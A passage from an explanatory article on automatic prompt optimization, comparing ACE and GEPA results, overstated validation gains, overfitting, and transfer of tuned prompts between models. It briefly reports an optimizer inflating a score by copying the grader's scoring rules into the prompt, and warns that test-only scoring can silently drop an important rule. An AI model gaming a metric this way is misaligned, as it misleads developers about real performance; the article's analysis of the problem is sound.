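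The ACE method keeps a list of separate lessons. One model attempts the tasks, a second extracts lessons from the attempts, and a third turns these into short entries. Ordinary code then adds the entries to the list and merges near-duplicates, so no model rewrites the whole list. Each entry also has counts of how often it helped or misled the agent.

On AppWorld, ACE raised DeepSeek-V3.1's average score from 42.4% to 59.4%, while GEPA raised it to 46.4%. When the researchers had a model rewrite the full list each time, ACE's gain on the standard tasks fell from 17 points to under 4. ACE and GEPA scored less than a point apart on translating questions into database queries.

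These results seem compatible with the advice to shorten prompts, because Anthropic mostly cut general rules and examples from Claude Code's system prompt, whereas ACE adds detailed knowledge of one environment, including working code for its apps. Zhang, Hu and colleagues acknowledge that some tasks need only a short instruction or a single rule. *Meta Context Engineering via Agentic Skill Evolution* (2026), which presents a successor to ACE, reports learned contexts of 1,500 to 86,000 tokens, depending on the task.

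Long lists also cost less than their length suggests. ACE's calls averaged about 25,000 input tokens, compared with 11,000 for GEPA's. But in a test with GPT-5.1, OpenAI's servers had already stored 92% of the input from earlier calls, and the resulting discount cut input costs by 83%.

### Gains on newer models

If capable models didn't need careful prompts, tuning should help them less. The evidence that it does is mixed. On AppWorld's standard tasks, ACE gained 17 points with DeepSeek-V3.1 but only 6 with the newer GPT-5.1. It also gained only 6 with gpt-oss-120b, the weakest of the three, so the size of the gain didn't depend only on the model's ability.

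Lesort, López de Aberasturi Gómez and colleagues (2026) also found no simple pattern in *Benchmarking Prompt Optimization of Large Language Models With Chess*. They ran six optimizers on eight fairly cheap models, starting from a one-sentence request to solve a chess puzzle. Gemini 3.5 Flash Lite improved most, from 26.3% to 33.9%. No optimizer improved GPT-5.6 Luna's starting score of 31.7%, and one lowered it to 23.2%. But GPT-4o mini, the weakest model, didn't improve significantly either.

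Lumer and colleagues report the clearest result on a strong model. They tested GPT-5.4 on 500 tasks about topics that didn't appear in the training or validation sets, and their three tuning runs produced gains of 8, 11 and 13 points. *Compile as Hypothesis* (Yang and Li, 2026) reports a large gain for GPT-6 on one task, but the test used only 20 examples, and the gain came partly from the optimizer copying the scoring rules into the prompt. Nobody seems to have published a careful test on the strongest models of late 2026.

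The gain from tuning may depend more on the quality of the starting prompt than on the model. Hu and Tang (2026), in *The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops*, used GEPA to tune prompts for a small model, Qwen3.5-4B. Starting from a simple prompt, the model gained about 19 points at sorting questions by type. When they ran GEPA again from its own best prompt, the model gained only 1 or 2 more. It gained nothing on GSM8K, where it already solved 95% of the problems. A developer who has already tested and revised a prompt several times should therefore expect much less than the published gains.

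### Scores that overstate the gain

An optimizer that tries many prompts on a few examples will tend to pick a lucky one. Suppose 20 prompts are equally good and each succeeds 60% of the time. The highest score will average about 82% with 16 validation examples and about 66% with 256, but the chosen prompt's real success rate is still 60%. Statisticians call this overestimate the *winner's curse*.

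The size of the problem varies. In *Beyond Aggregate Accuracy*, Mitra and Mahmud (2026) had GPT-5 rewrite prompts for two smaller models and found a moderate difference between the two kinds of score. The table shows gains in points out of 100.

| Test | Gain on validation examples | Gain on new examples |
|---|---|---|
| Lumer and colleagues, research agent, 24 validation tasks | 20.2 | 7.9 |
| Hu and Tang, simple starting prompt, 16 validation examples | 38.8 | 19.2 |
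| Hu and Tang, tuned starting prompt, 16 validation examples | 25.0 | 1.6 |
| Mitra and Mahmud, average of five benchmarks | 7.9 | 5.2 |

Hu and Tang found that GEPA's two scores differed by at most 3 points when it started from the simple prompt and had 256 validation examples. Surprisingly, GEPA didn't find better prompts with the larger set. The small set mainly gave a false impression of how good the prompts were. Hu and Tang tested only small models, on short tasks without tools.

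A tuned prompt can also be worse than the one it replaces. *TextReg* (2026) links this kind of overfitting to prompts that grow longer and accumulate narrow rules for particular examples. In *MAGE* (2026), prompts that GEPA had tuned on 30 examples scored 34.0%, while the starting prompt scored 62.4%. The test had only 50 questions, but the drop is too large for chance alone to explain. To avoid adopting a worse prompt, a developer can set some examples aside and use them only to compare the finished prompt with the original. Hu and Tang found that 64 such examples removed the average bias, although a single estimate was still off by about 6 points.

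### Moving a tuned prompt to another model

A developer who changes models may have to tune the prompt again, though some of the benefit can carry over. In the GEPA study, prompts tuned for Qwen3 8B raised GPT-4.1 Mini's average by 9 points, which was three-quarters of the gain from tuning on GPT-4.1 Mini itself. *One Model, Many Modes* (2026) reports that system prompts found with a very small Qwen3 model made the creative writing of two larger Qwen3 models more varied and original.

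Other tests were less encouraging. When *Surrogate Fidelity* (2026) exchanged tuned prompts among 11 models, accuracy fell by 1.4% on average. In *APO-DD* (2026), some prompts for separating the conversations in a group chat improved Qwen3.5-9B but made Gemma-4-12B perform worse than it did with the short starting prompt.

In the chess experiment, using a prompt tuned for one model on another raised the score in 31 of 49 cases. The prompt tuned for Gemini 3.5 Flash Lite produced the largest gain on its own model but made five of the seven other models worse. The prompt tuned for one of the weakest models improved all seven others, and DeepSeek V4 Pro did better with it than with any prompt tuned for DeepSeek itself.

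One possible reason is that a tuned prompt contains two kinds of text. An explanation of how the second search works should help any model that lacks it, while a correction for one model's bad habit may mislead a model that doesn't have the habit. None of these studies separates the two.

### What people still have to supply

Prompt optimizers could save people from choosing the wording by hand, at least for tasks with plenty of examples and a reliable automatic score. Lumer and colleagues argue that people could write most of the useful rules themselves, since a "hand-written" version kept about 57% of the gain. But they made that version by deleting the memorized answers from the tuned prompt, so they didn't test what a person would have written without seeing the tuned prompt.

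Models write the text in both GEPA and ACE, but their proposals need testing. When Hu and Tang had small Qwen models revise their own instructions, the first rewrite of a one-sentence prompt often helped. After that, only 4% to 39% of rewrites improved on the previous version, and using a somewhat stronger model to write them made little difference. This may partly explain why instruction files that a model generates without testing seldom help.

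Someone has to choose the examples and the measure of success used for testing. The GEPA study used 150 training examples and 300 validation examples for each of three of its tasks. The feedback also has to be informative. When Lumer and colleagues replaced separate comments on each aspect of a citation with one overall number, the average result on new topics went from a 7.5-point gain to a 2-point loss, though they ran each version only twice. ACE can also make results worse without reliable feedback. In one test on financial documents, using ACE without the correct answers lowered DeepSeek-V3.1's accuracy from 70.7% to 67.3%.

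Writing a good measure takes much the same knowledge as writing a good prompt. If the booking service's maintainers used GEPA to tune AGENTS.md and scored each version only by the project's tests, a rewrite could drop the rule against renaming columns without lowering the score. They could add a check for renamed columns, but only if they already knew the rule mattered.
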